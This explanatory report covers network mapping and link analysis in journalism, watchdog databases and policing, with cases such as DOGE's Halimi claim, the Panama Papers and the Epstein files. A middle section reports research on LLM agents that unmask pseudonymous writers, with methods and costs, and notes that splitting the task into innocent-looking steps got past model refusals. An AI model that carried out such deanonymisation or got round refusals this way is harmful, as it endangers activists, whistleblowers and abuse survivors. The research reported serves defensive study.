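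A government can reasonably decide not to hire Halimi because he is a former Taliban official, but his past does not make his fee Taliban funding. ProPublica found records showing that none of the institute's work involved payments to the Taliban. In May, Nate Cavanaugh, whom DOGE had installed as the institute's president, told Fox News that DOGE couldn't work out why Halimi was being paid. ProPublica found that Cavanaugh had already received detailed records of Halimi's work.

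Correct wording might not have saved his relatives. If ProPublica's account is right, the Taliban's agents were asking about his real work for the Americans, which DOGE's accurate first post had already revealed. The danger in Afghanistan therefore probably came from the true link, though the false meaning given to it damaged his reputation in the United States. Neither ProPublica nor Blaze Media reports that AI found the contract, and DOGE staff already had the institute's files.

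### Guilt by association

On a network map, Halimi's case is a chain of two links. The institute paid Halimi, and Halimi once belonged to the Taliban. A search that follows the chain will correctly report that the institute and the Taliban are connected. But the two links don't show that the institute funded the Taliban, because payment and membership don't pass along a chain the way ownership does.

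Guilt by association means judging people by the conduct of those they are linked to. A link is strong evidence when it is itself the suspected misconduct, as when a minister secretly owns a company that wins a contract from the ministry. It is much weaker when it only places someone near the suspected misconduct, as when a minister has met the company's owner. Meetings can still justify a closer look, because conflicts of interest do leave such traces. But public figures meet many people, and the map doesn't show how many of those meetings led to nothing.

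Dense maps tend to hide this weakness because one document can produce a huge number of lines. A leaked mailing list of 200 people, with a line between every two members, gives 200 × 199 ÷ 2 = 19,900 links, all based on one file that may be out of date. Publishers also clean up their data. For example, ICIJ removed people and companies with no apparent connections from its database. That makes sense in a tool for following connections, but it means that everybody a user finds there is connected to something.

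A long chain of links is also less reliable than its individual links. The invented contract map at the start needed four links to close its loop, and it would look just as complete if one of them were wrong. If each link has a 90 per cent chance of being right, and the errors are independent, the chance that all four are right is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 66 per cent.

Police analysts have long had rules against presenting a guessed link as a confirmed one. The UNODC's *Criminal Intelligence Manual for Analysts* tells them to grade the source and the information separately. A link counts as confirmed, and gets a solid line, only if the source is generally reliable and the information is either beyond doubt or known to the source first-hand. Other links get a dotted line. In one of the manual's examples, Cornell and Erle help run the same social club. The chart places both men inside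 the club but draws no line between them, because the analyst has no information that they deal with each other. By that standard, every line between two colonists in Healy's Boston exercise would be a guess. The manual also requires a written report with every analysis and allows a chart only as an addition to it. It is less careful when it tells analysts that "Your targets are criminals", which is a poor assumption to bring to an unconfirmed link.

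Publishers of ownership data give their own warnings. ICIJ tells users that offshore companies have legitimate uses, that a listing does not imply illegal or improper conduct, and that they should confirm identities by address because many people share names. OpenSanctions uses the label "entity of interest" for people and companies it lists for reasons other than sanctions, and explains that the label does not imply wrongdoing. Its inclusion criteria ask source lists for a birth date, nationality and some form of national ID, because merely listing John Smith as a person of interest doesn't give enough detail to identify him. These warnings are sound, but they sit on web pages, so someone who downloads ICIJ's data and loads it into another map gets the names and links without the warning.

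### What each link should show

The remedy is to attach the caution to the link itself. A careful map records the source, the dates, the type of relationship, how confident the mapmaker is, and how someone can contest it. For Halimi, two such links would look roughly like this:

| | Institute of Peace and Halimi | Halimi and the Taliban |
|---|---|---|
| Source | The institute's contract records | His own interview with Deutsche Welle |
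| Date | Contract cancelled 31 March 2025 | From 1998; left after his detention in 2002–03 |
| Type | Paid for training, research and advice | Foreign ministry official, then chief of protocol |
| Confidence | Confirmed by DOGE and former institute staff | Confirmed by Halimi |
| To contest | A named contact who has to reply | A named contact who has to reply |

No one could honestly summarize that table as "payments to Taliban," because the dates rule out current membership and the type shows what the money was for.

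A single confidence score is too crude for a map made by software. The document may be wrong, the program may have misread it, or entity resolution may have attached it to the wrong person. A reader can check the first two by opening the document, but an accurate document about another man with the same name will look fine. The map should therefore keep the evidence for the match, such as a shared birth date or address, separate from the evidence for the relationship.

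The right to contest a link does little good if the person doesn't know the link exists or can't get an answer. When Ramirez phoned TransUnion, staff repeatedly told him that his report carried no alert. The letter that finally disclosed the alert didn't explain how to dispute it, and the company removed it only after he wrote again on a lawyer's advice. From July 2027, bank customers in the EU will have a clearer way to object. As Huyut notes, a new anti-money-laundering regulation will let them obtain an explanation of certain decisions made with AI, including a refusal to accept them as customers, and challenge those decisions.

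Halimi had no such route. DOGE had fired everyone he worked with at the institute, and in one of his last interviews with Asher-Schapiro and Bing he asked whether they could get him a meeting with Musk.

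## What does AI change for people who write anonymously?

Halimi's real name was in the institute's files, so anyone with the files could put him on a map. Someone who posts under an invented name appears on a map only as an account until somebody works out who runs it, which is called deanonymisation. Activists, whistleblowers and people who have left abusive partners often count on nobody making the effort to identify them.

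### The Medico rap sheets

Facts about a person can be public but so scattered or hard to collect that almost nobody knows them. American lawyers call the resulting protection practical obscurity. Schulz's *U.S. Department of Justice v. Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press* traces its entry into freedom-of-information law to a 1989 Supreme Court ruling about one man's criminal record.

A CBS correspondent and the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press asked the FBI for the "rap sheets" of the Medico brothers, which list a person's arrests, charges and convictions. The FBI compiles rap sheets on millions of people from what local, state and federal agencies send it, according to the case summary in FIRE's *United States Department of Justice et al. v. Reporters Committee*. The requesters sued in 1979. As the other brothers died, the FBI released their files, but it refused to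 release the file of Charles, the last one alive, according to the Reporters Committee's own history of the case. On 22 March 1989 the Supreme Court ruled unanimously for the government. The U.S. Department of Justice (1989), which had won, called the ruling "strikingly broad" in *Reporters Committee Decided Broadly*.

MTSU's encyclopedia entry *Department of Justice v. Reporters Committee For Freedom of the Press* notes that the correspondent could still have looked up Medico's arrests at local courthouses. The court protected the FBI's compilation, so anyone who wanted the same information had to go from courthouse to courthouse. But the court ruled only on what the government must hand over, so the ruling doesn't apply when someone uses a program to make a compilation instead of asking the FBI for one.

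European judges have reasoned similarly. Paleka, Lermen and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Agents Enable Mass Profiling* that in 2014 the EU's highest court ordered Google to delist a 1998 newspaper notice about a man's debt, even though the notice was public.

Pseudonymous accounts also rely on the effort it takes to identify someone. One comment mentions a city, another a profession, and a third an unusual hobby. Someone who patiently read three hundred comments might well guess the author, but until recently few people were worth that much effort.

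### Putting names to accounts

In February 2026, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues published *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, which tested how well AI agents could identify anonymous writers from their posts. To be able to check the results without unmasking people who were hiding, they chose 338 users of Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, who had linked to their LinkedIn pages in their profiles. A language model summarised each user's posts, removing names, usernames, web addresses and other details that would lead straight to the person, but leaving in employers, cities and hobbies. An agent with web search then tried to name each writer. It got 226 right, or 67 per cent, at a cost of $1 to $4 a profile.

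The researchers ran the same kind of test on three smaller groups:

| Group | People | Named correctly | Named wrongly | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacker News users | 338 | 226 | 25 | 90% |
| Academics on Reddit | 25 | 13 | 5 | 72% |
| Reddit users discussing their careers | 36 | 9 | 1 | 90% |
| Scientists in anonymised interviews | 33 | 9 | 2 | 82% |

The scientists are the only people in the table who were really anonymous. In December 2025 the AI company Anthropic published 1,250 interviews with professionals about their use of AI, after removing identifying details. Li (2026) used ordinary AI tools to link 6 of 24 scientists' interviews to particular published works in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*. Lermen and colleagues later picked 33 scientists who had talked about their past research. They had no answer key for these interviews, so they judged each match by hand,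 and the nine matches are their best estimate.

The researchers then tried matching on a larger scale, searching about 89,000 Hacker News accounts for those belonging to 987 people with LinkedIn profiles. A language model condensed each account into a short biography, and a program shortlisted the biographies most like each LinkedIn profile. Models then reasoned about which candidate fitted best and gave a confidence score, so that an attacker could discard doubtful matches. With the confidence threshold set so that 99 per cent of the matches were right, the system found 45.1 per cent of the people, while an older method found 0.1 per cent.

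The older method comes from a well-known attack on the Netflix Prize data, in which two computer scientists matched anonymous film ratings to public reviews. It needs information in neat tables, which forum posts don't provide. Reasoning made most of the difference, since the system found only 4.4 per cent when it relied on similarity alone. Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, found that agents also do better on the Netflix problem. In its sparsest version, agents recovered 79.2 per cent of identities, against 56.0 per cent for a classical matching program.

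### Harder targets

The Hacker News users had put LinkedIn links in their public profiles, so they had little reason to conceal their employers. Lermen and colleagues say these profiles were much easier to identify than most pseudonymous accounts. The Reddit users discussing their careers, who mostly wrote about general software topics, were harder to identify.

How much someone writes also affects how easily they can be identified. In another test, the researchers split Reddit users' film discussions into two halves and tried to rejoin them. At 90 per cent precision, they matched 3.1 per cent of the people who had mentioned one film in both halves and 48.1 per cent of those who had mentioned ten or more. A dissident who posts rarely and carefully is closer to the first group, while someone who has chatted on the same account for eight years is closer to the second, even if every post was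 harmless.

Lermen and colleagues accept that their recall is probably higher than it would be on the wider internet, but argue that the rate of wrong guesses should be similar. Their own results give some reason to doubt this, because the agent named the wrong person for 7 per cent of the Hacker News users and 20 per cent of the Reddit academics. With only 25 academics, however, the second figure could be partly due to chance.

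A bigger problem is the base rate, the one that undid TransUnion's alerts. In most of the matching tests, every account had a true match somewhere in the pool. Real searches are rarely like that, so the researchers worked out what happens when most accounts have no match:

precision = πT ÷ (πT + πM + (1 − π)F)

Here π is the share of accounts that have a match in the pool. Of those accounts, the program matches a share T correctly and a share M to the wrong person. F is the share of accounts with no match that the program names anyway. When π is tiny, the result depends almost entirely on F.

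The researchers report that even if only one account in 10,000 has a match, the program would still find about 9 per cent of the matches at 90 per cent precision. Suppose an agency checks a million accounts against a list of 10,000 known activists, and only 100 of the accounts belong to anyone on the list. At the reported rates, the program would name nine of them correctly and about one person wrongly. That is about one error among the 999,900 accounts with no match, but the test included only 5,000 such accounts. A program that made no mistakes on those 5,000 could easily still make one in every 10,000. In the agency's search, that would mean about 100 wrong names and nine right ones, a precision of 8 per cent. The 9 per cent figure may be correct, but the test was too small to show it.

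Later work on the Anthropic interviews better shows how often people can be identified when they weren't selected for being easy to find. Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, tried all 1,250 interviews and could verify 43 matches, or 3.4 per cent. An earlier attempt by the same group, Li, Wen and Li (2026), in *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification*, counted 53. Only 125 of the interviewees were scientists, and most other professionals don't publish papers that a search engine can match to a description of their work. These counts may be low because they exclude correct guesses that nobody can verify.

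Wen and Li also had a model write 822 fictional interviews based on real people who had introduced themselves on a Reddit question-and-answer forum, so that the correct identities were known. The best systems named 47 to 48 per cent of them. These people had publicised themselves, so the result is a poor guide to the risk for the average person. Two other findings are more worrying for careful writers. Three of the models named 15 to 28 per cent of the people without web search, using only their training data, so taking down a page doesn't necessarily help. And six of the systems gave reliable confidence ratings. Between 18 and 45 per cent of all the names they offered were right, but among those they marked as high-confidence it was 89 to 97 per cent.

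### What it costs

At $1 to $4 a profile, running the agent on 10,000 accounts costs $10,000 to $40,000, less than many organisations pay one employee for a year.

The best comparison with human labour comes from a December 2026 experiment by Paleka and colleagues, some of whom also worked on the February paper. It tested a slightly different task, answering intrusive questions about named, consenting volunteers. Three professional investigators spent about four hours and $284 on each volunteer and scored 55 per cent. An agent reached the same score for $16, according to the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿 (2026) in *AI 已经能开盒所有人* (roughly, "AI can already dox everyone"). With $70 to spend, the agent scored 78 per cent. There were only seven volunteers, and the investigators couldn't make phone calls or visits, which they often rely on. Still, at the investigators' rate, investigating 10,000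 people would take 40,000 hours, about a year of full-time work for twenty people, and cost $2.8 million.

The low price also makes a low success rate tolerable. An agent that could name only 3.4 per cent of 10,000 accounts, the rate in the full set of interviews, would produce 340 names for about $30 to $120 each. A motivated person with a modest budget can now watch a whole movement without a large staff. One such movement is the activists who blog on NoBlogs, who are already the subject of one network map.

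Once someone knows an anonymous writer's name, AI tools can find much more about them. Paleka and colleagues' agent wrote dossiers averaging 12,800 words on about 140 volunteers, for around $100 each. It worked out one volunteer's home address from the domain name of an email address. It also found some people's anonymous social media accounts, so an investigator can go from a known person to their anonymous accounts, as well as the reverse. Lacsina reported in *This AI can search the web and piece together your life* that Clearview, known for its facial-recognition software, is testing a tool that finds a person's possible aliases, associates and social accounts.

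Of the 89 volunteers who read their dossiers in full, 97 per cent found at least one mistake. One dossier listed the family cat's Facebook account as a volunteer's sister. A reporter would have to check for such mistakes before publishing, but an agency that only wants to frighten a movement may not care much if some of the names are wrong.

### Can anyone block it?

Lermen and colleagues doubt that AI companies could stop people from identifying anonymous writers by having their models refuse. Their system breaks the job into summarising posts, searching for similar profiles and ranking candidates, all tasks that thousands of legitimate customers request every day. Li also got past safeguards by splitting the search into innocent-looking tasks. Ko and colleagues found that agents sometimes linked people to their identities during harmless tasks, without being asked.

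Refusals reduce the harm. When Wen and Li instructed the models not to identify anyone, average accuracy on a sample of 143 transcripts fell from 75 to 22 per cent. But in 37 per cent of the answers that withheld the name, the model had already come across it while searching, which a company that checks only the final answer would miss. Many answers also described the person in enough detail for a reader to identify them.

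Two of the five best systems in Wen and Li's test, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 Flash, are models that anyone can download and run privately, without a company monitoring them. When a model stays on a company's servers, the company might be able to detect misuse by its scale. A person who looks up one account resembles any other user, but a customer who runs the same sequence on 10,000 accounts leaves a pattern. None of these studies tested whether a provider could spot it. Paleka and colleagues want developers to measure a model's ability to identify anonymous writers before they release it, as they already do with hacking.

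Forums can make bulk copying harder by limiting how fast outsiders can download posts. This protects new posts better than old ones, which may already be in archives circulating online. Lermen and colleagues got their Reddit comments from such archives.

Organisations that publish interviews or chat logs have better options, such as using a language model to rewrite revealing passages as well as removing names. Li and colleagues found that agents could still identify between 26 and 40 of the 53 vulnerable interviews after standard software had removed the names. When a language model also rewrote the revealing passages, the number fell to between 0 and 7, and about three-quarters of the useful information survived.

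Individual writers can't easily do the same, because the clues are spread over years. *Aggregation-Aware Synthetic Text Generation Against Authorship Re-Identification* (2026) argues for protecting an account's whole history together, since posts that are safe individually can identify the writer when combined. False details help a little. Replacing true details with plausible false ones roughly halved accuracy in Wen and Li's test, although some models dismissed the contradictions as transcription errors. One of Paleka and colleagues' volunteers tried planting false details online, including thanks to an invented girlfriend in a paper's acknowledgements. The agent's dossier noted that he seemed to be deliberately obscuring things, and checking on the girlfriend used only about 5 per cent more of its budget.

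### Reporters and covert accounts

Reporters could use the same ability to find out who is behind covert influence accounts, which pose as ordinary citizens to promote a government's or company's views. They already use similar agents to research people whose names they know. *Epstein Files Engine* (2026) describes a document-search agent at The New York Times that produced more than 60 reports on named people in the first weeks of an investigation, including who appeared alongside them in the files. Its developers did not instruct it to recover redacted text.

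Investigators usually expose influence networks through link analysis, which can show that fifty accounts belong together without naming anyone. Lippold's *Seeing What Is Already There, Chapter 4* lists the signs that give fake accounts away: shared servers, the same wording, the same links, and posts that go up at the same moment.

Deanonymisation would work best against someone like a minister who praises his own policies from a second account, because he will bring his own knowledge and habits to both accounts. It should work much worse against a paid writer posing as a retired nurse from Ohio, because the invented biography will match nobody or, worse, a real retired nurse. None of the studies above tested this. If it is true, the method is more useful for finding sincere people than professional liars, and a government looking for its critics is usually looking for sincere people.

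## What have journalists and watchdogs done with these tools?

The best-known network map in journalism came from the Panama Papers, a leak of 11.5 million documents from Mossack Fonseca, a Panamanian law firm that set up offshore companies for clients. An anonymous source gave the files to two reporters at the German newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung, who shared them with ICIJ. Newsrooms in dozens of countries began publishing in April 2016, after about a year of work.

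### From the leak to the story

Fortune (2017) put the Panama Papers leak at 2.6 terabytes, too much for anyone to read. According to Dataconomy, ICIJ's data unit converted the scanned pages into text and indexed them so that its network of 380 journalists could search for names. The unit also loaded the data into Neo4j, a graph database, and gave reporters a visual tool for exploring the connections.

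In Iceland, the search led to the prime minister, Sigmundur Davíð Gunnlaugsson, and a company called Wintris in the British Virgin Islands. A map with dates would show his link to Wintris as ended, because he had sold his half to his wife for one dollar at the end of 2009. Wintris mattered because it held claims on Iceland's collapsed banks, which made his wife's company one of the creditors his government was dealing with. The reporter Jóhannes Kristjánsson spent the winter working on the story largely alone. ICIJ recalled ten years later that he turned to its online newsroom for advice and company. When a television crew asked Gunnlaugsson about Wintris, he walked out of the interview. He stepped down as prime minister within days of publication.

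Later projects automated more of the searching. For the Luanda Leaks, an investigation into the business empire of Isabel dos Santos, a daughter of Angola's former president, ICIJ and Quartz built a system that looked for the kind of document a reporter wanted, whatever its language or spelling. ICIJ (2024) announced that its free program Datashare can now turn documents into a graph of people and companies. The program can run on a reporter's own computer, so the files don't have to go to an outside company.

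People still have to do most of the checking:

| Stage | What the software does | What people have to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Receiving the files | Stores them on a secure server | Who the source is, and whether the files are genuine and matter to the public |
| Reading | Turns scans into text and extracts names | Whether the names and roles match the page |
| Searching | Finds the same names in other records | Which names to look for, and whether a match is the same person |
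| Confirming | Very little | Whether a flight log, register or interview supports the link |
| Publishing | Draws the diagram | What the people named have to say, and whom to leave out |

### Inside Deutsche Bank

In November 2026, a group of newsrooms began publishing stories based on 15.6 million documents that two whistleblowers had taken from Deutsche Bank, Germany's largest bank. GIJN's *How a Global South-Led Reporting Collective Broke the 'Inside Deutsche Bank' Mega-Leak* (2026) describes a year of work led by Indian journalist Josy Joseph and South African journalist Khadija Sharife. Frederik Obermaier and Bastian Obermayer, who had received the Panama Papers a decade earlier, shared the byline with them on the main story, *Inside Deutsche Bank* (2026).

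Mossack Fonseca's files mostly recorded who owned what, so reporters had to work out for themselves what was suspicious. Many of the Deutsche Bank files are the bank's own internal investigations, so a search may turn up an employee's written suspicion about a client. That is much better evidence than a matching name, but it is still one person's view, and a reporter has to find out what the employee knew and what the bank did next.

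The stories about Jeffrey Epstein, the financier and convicted sex offender who died in jail in 2019, show how much the wording matters. GIJN reports that the leak shows almost $600 million in suspicious payments linked to him, and Inside Deutsche Bank (2026), the project's website, puts this at double the previously known figure. Banks call a payment suspicious when it needs a closer look, so the label doesn't prove a crime. According to another headline on the site, the documents "connect" companies owned by Donald Trump to laundromats, schemes that pass dirty money through many companies to hide where it came from. Readers can't tell from the headline whether, for example, the companies' managers took part or a buyer paid with money whose origin the managers didn't know.

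The reporters also had to weigh their sources. Ogunlesi (2026) explains in *The Leak* that the whistleblowers handed over the files through lawyers and took no money from the newsrooms. They may still be entitled to a share of any penalties the bank pays to the US government. That possible payment doesn't make the documents less genuine, but it is a reason to ask what the sources might have left out. The reporters reviewed the records independently and published the bank's response in full.

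More than 230 journalists have worked on the files, which are stored on servers in Europe that run open-source software. The group won't put the raw data online, but other journalists and researchers can request access from the Data and Research Center (DARC), which builds tools for investigators. Pereira, in *Deutsche Bank leak*, reports that the disclosures have prompted official investigations, though less than three weeks after publication it is too early to know whether any will lead to charges or fines.

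### When a model suggests the story

CalMatters, a non-profit newsroom in California, uses a model to find stories. Its Digital Democracy database covers every word state legislators say in hearings, every vote they cast, and the donations and gifts they receive. AI transcribes the hearings, facial recognition identifies the speakers, and staff correct the names daily, according to GIJN's *Tips for Using AI as a Reporting Tool to Uncover Wrongdoing*. A separate model looks for patterns, such as a legislator voting against the interests of top donors, and posts leads on a password-protected page for journalists. The first leads were boring, so the team retrained the model on what editors considered newsworthy.

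One lead concerned legislators who avoided voting no on controversial bills by not voting at all, so the bills failed without anyone opposing them on the record. The model could count the missing votes but couldn't show why they were missing, since a legislator may also miss a vote because of illness or another meeting. Reporters spent months on the question before they published. According to GIJN, the story changed how legislators behaved.

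In June 2026 the Center for News, Technology & Innovation (CNTI) reviewed 44 academic and industry studies of AI in investigative journalism. It found that reporters mostly use AI to narrow down records and then do the rest themselves. For example, the Atlanta Journal-Constitution, investigating doctors who had sexually abused patients, used machine learning to narrow over 100,000 documents from regulators to about 6,000 that probably described a case. Reporters in East Africa exposed collusion over municipal contracts by matching government records with leaked documents, which required a lot of manual checking.

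The review also describes newsrooms that abandoned AI tools because they couldn't rely on the output, even though the tools were good at spotting anomalies. Many investigative teams prefer simpler models, such as decision trees, because a person can follow each step. The AI tools work best in English, and many serve only one project, so small newsrooms struggle to afford them. CalMatters gave up on generative AI for reading disclosure forms and went back to PDF Plumber, a free program that a journalist wrote.

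In Norway, journalists can use a network map to trace the ownership of fishing vessels. The country publishes a record of every registered fishing trip, with the vessel, species, weight, time and area. Fabrizio Palumbo, a data journalism professor at OsloMet university, worked with newsrooms to compare reported catches with quotas, but in two years they found no clear discrepancies. They then reorganised the data so that reporters could look up a vessel and see its ownership links and quota allocations as a graph. If one family owned five boats through five different companies, the graph would reveal the connection, which no single trip record would show. A language model also writes weekly newsletters from the database on subjects each journalist chooses, such as cod catches or new vessels. GIJN's account mentions no exposé based on the database. The same design would work for mining permits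 or public contracts.

### Aleph and its gatekeepers

OCCRP's search platform Aleph lets reporters compare their own material with other people's records. OCCRP rewrote it from scratch and announced that the new version, Aleph Pro, would come out on 15 December 2025 (*Aleph Proᴮᴱᵀᴬ launches Monday!*, 2025).

In GIJN's *Aleph Pro Tutorial*, OCCRP data editor Marc Hofer starts with a list of companies, such as the operators at a port. The user uploads the list as a spreadsheet, and Aleph Pro searches for each company in about 250 datasets from more than 180 countries and shows where it found possible matches. One might be in the Panama Papers and another in a Slovak register of companies that do business with the state. Hofer advises including tax numbers, telephone numbers and addresses because names alone work less well, as we would expect from the base-rate problem.

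Reporters used the older Aleph for the Azerbaijani Laundromat, an investigation that traced billions of dollars through shell companies used to bribe European officials, according to GIJN's *Tipsheet for Reporters*. In *Aleph Pro*, OCCRP also promised confidence scores for links and automatic risk scores for people and companies. Confidence scores could help reporters separate confirmed links from guesses, but risk scores seem more dangerous because someone can act on the number without checking the documents behind it.

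Aleph holds both public records and restricted leaks. OCCRP (2025) promised that anyone would still be able to search the public records in Aleph Pro, although Hofer's tutorial directs new users to a request form first. According to *OCCRP Aleph*, a guide by the open-source investigations group Bellingcat, users could browse the older version without an account. To export results or set up a project, they had to name their organisation and their role in it and submit evidence of relevant previous work, such as articles. Protected datasets needed further approval. According to OCCRP's *How to create an account or reset your password*, its research and data team judges applications case by case, with separate user groups for reporters, journalists, researchers and NGOs. OCCRP also reviews each leaked or hacked dataset for public interest before adding it.

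These requirements favour people who already have a career in this work. A student, or a resident of a small town who suspects the mayor of wrongdoing, has few articles to submit. Companies that make money from investigations may have to pay. Neither police nor people named in the leaks have their own user group, so someone who appears there by mistake can't check the entry unless they qualify as a reporter or researcher. OpenSanctions has a similar policy for free access to its data. Its *Free and non-commercial use* tells applicants to expect a request for their outlet and a byline or portfolio, a non-profit registration, or an institutional email address.

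OCCRP's vetting protects its data, but OCCRP cannot control who uses the older version of its software. That version was open source, and by April 2025 more than 60 organisations were running their own copies. A security service could load its own files into a copy without OCCRP's approval. DARC maintains a successor called OpenAleph. Aleph's public records have also been searchable through Maltego, a link-analysis product whose users include police.

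### Watchdogs on the left and right

LittleSis maps the ties between American companies, politicians and donors. The Public Accountability Initiative, a left-leaning non-profit, has run it since 2009. Volunteers add relationships such as board seats, jobs and donations, with a source for each, and a companion tool draws these relationships as a diagram. Campaigners against an oil company can use LittleSis to see which of the company's directors also sit on the board of a bank or a university.

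Americans for Public Trust, a conservative group, launched FollowForeignMoney.org in August 2026. Like the grant search tool by the activist known as DataRepublican, it tracks money going to non-profits. *Watchdog Sounds Alarm On The Left's Massive Foreign Money Pipeline* (Kapper, 2026) reported that the database lists more than $5 billion that foreign governments, individuals and charities have sent to US non-profits since 2002. The group wrote to all 50 governors and to officials on six congressional committees, urging them to use the database.

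Its largest entries include $305 million from the Berger Action Fund, associated with the Swiss billionaire Hansjörg Wyss, to the Sixteen Thirty Fund, which supports liberal causes. A Sixteen Thirty spokesperson called Americans for Public Trust a right-wing organisation "bought and paid for by Leonard Leo", a conservative legal activist, and accused it of attacking only its opponents. The spokesperson also said the fund follows the law on foreign money.

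That complaint doesn't show that any entry is wrong. LittleSis also chooses its targets for a political reason, and the board seats it lists are still real. But someone who used only one of these databases could easily conclude that all the hidden influence was on the other side.

The links here have to be interpreted as carefully as Halimi's contract. The foreign-money database lists Energy Foundation China at $104 million. That money came from British and Swiss foundations, though many readers will assume it came from China, and the recipient is a charity registered in California that works in China. ClimateWorks, listed at $582 million, gives grants in 50 countries. The $5 billion total therefore measures money that reached American non-profits, and only part of it can have gone to influencing American politics.

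The usual starting point for tracking lobbying in the United States is OpenSecrets, a non-partisan group that compiles federal disclosure filings into searchable records of who paid which lobbyists. Those records lack whatever the filings leave out. Kapper found that the campaign group Common Cause and the trade union federation AFL-CIO had both lobbied on a bill to extend the ban on foreign donations to cover ballot initiatives, but the filings didn't record whether either supported it. A map that linked every such group to the bill wouldn't distinguish supporters from opponents.

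### The Epstein files

An American law, the Epstein Files Transparency Act, required the Justice Department to publish its records on Epstein. By February 2026 the department had released about three million pages, 180,000 images and 2,000 videos. The Reuters Institute interviewed editors at five newsrooms about how they searched the files. The BBC built its own search system because the official one was hard to use. The New York Times began with about 30 names and a set of questions from its earlier reporting, and treated what its AI tools found as tips. If an email mentioned a meeting, reporters looked for confirmation elsewhere, such as in flight logs. George Zornick, an editor at the Guardian, warned that AI can misread context and overstate someone's connection to Epstein.

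The public got the files at the same time, with no vetting, and programmers soon built tools to make them easier to search. Jmail presents Epstein's emails in a Gmail-style inbox and has reported 25 million visitors. Jikipedia turns the emails into dossiers on his associates. EpsteIn compares a user's LinkedIn contacts with names in the files.

Public access led to at least one major story. A BBC listener searched for initials, shortened names and places, and found an email in which Andrew Mountbatten-Windsor, the former Prince Andrew, appeared to share confidential documents with Epstein while he was a British trade envoy. She sent it to the BBC. In February 2026 police arrested him on suspicion of misconduct in public office, though an arrest does not establish guilt. A program that linked only exact matches of full names, like the one for the Swiss gazette, would not have connected those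 initials to him.

EpsteIn has the opposite weakness. If a user has 500 contacts and one in a hundred happens to share a name with someone in the files, the tool will return five people who may never have met Epstein. Even a correct match may only mean that the person was on a conference guest list.

A tool can be useful by reporting that it found nothing. According to Epstein Exposed, another public site, German visitors look for political connections, but the files contain no German politicians apart from names on generic lists of World Economic Forum attendees. The site's page *Deutsche Bank's Role* lists 38 transfers worth $56.8 million and marks all the amounts as unverified. That total is about a tenth of the suspicious payments reported from the bank leak. The two totals may count different things, but the gap suggests that a map built from one set of records can miss a lot.

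The hardest problem is that Epstein's victims are in the same network as the people who helped him. Fortune (2026) reported that a Deutsche Bank account called the Butterfly Trust paid nearly $3 million to alleged co-conspirators or to women with Eastern European surnames, and that the stated reasons were hotels, tuition and rent. A network map would give every recipient the same link to the trust, though some may have recruited girls for Epstein and others may have been victims. A tool that ranked people by how much he paid them would also mix the two groups.

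The release exposed victims. In early February the Justice Department withdrew several thousand documents and media files after victims' lawyers complained that names and other identifying details were visible. Charley Maher, Bellingcat's social media editor, told the Reuters Institute that many of the released files contained child sexual abuse material.

Taking a file off a government website doesn't remove the copies. epstein-data, a public archive of 1.39 million documents, offers them for download and lets visitors search 29,000 faces by uploading a photograph. That could help a reporter identify a powerful guest at a party, or let someone check whether a woman they know appears in the pictures. Public research can have stricter rules. On Bellingcat's chat server, which has about 40,000 members, people discussing the files must link to a source for every piece of information and may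 not speculate or publish anyone's private details.

### What changed afterwards

The strongest evidence that this reporting changes things comes from individual resignations. Gunnlaugsson stepped down as prime minister within days of the Wintris story, so another explanation is unlikely.

There is reasonable evidence that this kind of reporting helps governments recover money. By 2021 they had recovered more than $1.36 billion in taxes and penalties after the Panama Papers, according to ICIJ's own count. Tax authorities might have found some of it anyway, and nobody knows how much. Prosecutions have had mixed results, and files that support a news story may not meet a court's standards for evidence. In 2020 a New York court jailed a former Mossack Fonseca client and his accountant. But in 2024 a Panamanian judge acquitted all 28 defendants in the main trial there, partly because the authorities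 had not properly preserved the firm's electronic records.

Laws are harder to credit to any one story. The Panama Papers added to the pressure that led the EU to open company-ownership registers to the public in 2018, but the EU's highest court largely undid that gain in 2022. The foreign-money database can't have prompted the House of Representatives to pass the bill on foreign donations, because the bill passed in July 2026, a month before the database appeared, though the group's earlier reports may have helped.

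Most of the other evidence comes from the people who did the work. CalMatters staff are well placed to notice changes in how legislators vote, but they are judging their own project. The studies in CNTI's review are mainly qualitative, and many follow particular projects, so they are better evidence of how reporters use AI than of what happens after publication. Newsrooms also have more reason to describe investigations that worked than ones that failed.

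Investigations sometimes expose conduct that prosecutors cannot charge. For its China Targets project, ICIJ used leaked records and interviews to show how Chinese authorities pursued critics abroad and disguised political repression as ordinary criminal enforcement, partly through Interpol, the international police organisation. ICIJ (2026) reported that many of these efforts stayed within the existing rules, so Interpol and its member governments would have to change the rules to stop them.

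## How do police and immigration agencies use link analysis?

Police can demand phone and bank records and question the people in them, so their maps are usually more complete than a newsroom's. A wrong link can also do more damage, because it can lead to someone's arrest.

### Working outwards from a suspect

Suppose customs officers catch a courier with five kilos of cocaine. An analyst asks the courier's phone company for his call records, which list the number, time and duration of each call, and often the mast that handled it. The analyst then looks up who owns those numbers, which cars the courier has registered, who else has used his address, and who was with him during earlier police stops. Each new name can become the starting point for the same searches, a process investigators call contact chaining.

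The circle grows very fast. If everyone has 50 contacts, the courier's contacts lead to 50 × 50 = 2,500 people at the second step and 2,500 × 50 = 125,000 at the third. Real circles overlap because friends know each other. The last column shows what happens if half of each new person's contacts are already on the map:

| Steps from the courier | New people, no overlap | New people, half overlapping |
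|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 |
| 2 | 2,500 | 1,250 |
| 3 | 125,000 | 31,250 |

A single busy number can have the opposite effect. If one of the courier's 50 contacts is a pizza restaurant with 5,000 callers, the second step jumps from 2,500 people to 7,450. Analysts usually remove such numbers because they would otherwise fill the map with people connected only by having called the same restaurant.

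Suppose the courier has ten accomplices, all within two steps of him. If no contacts overlap, they are ten of 2,550 people, or 0.4 per cent. Chaining includes the accomplices but doesn't distinguish them from everyone else, so the analyst needs more specific evidence, such as a phone that called the courier before every shipment and was near the port each time.

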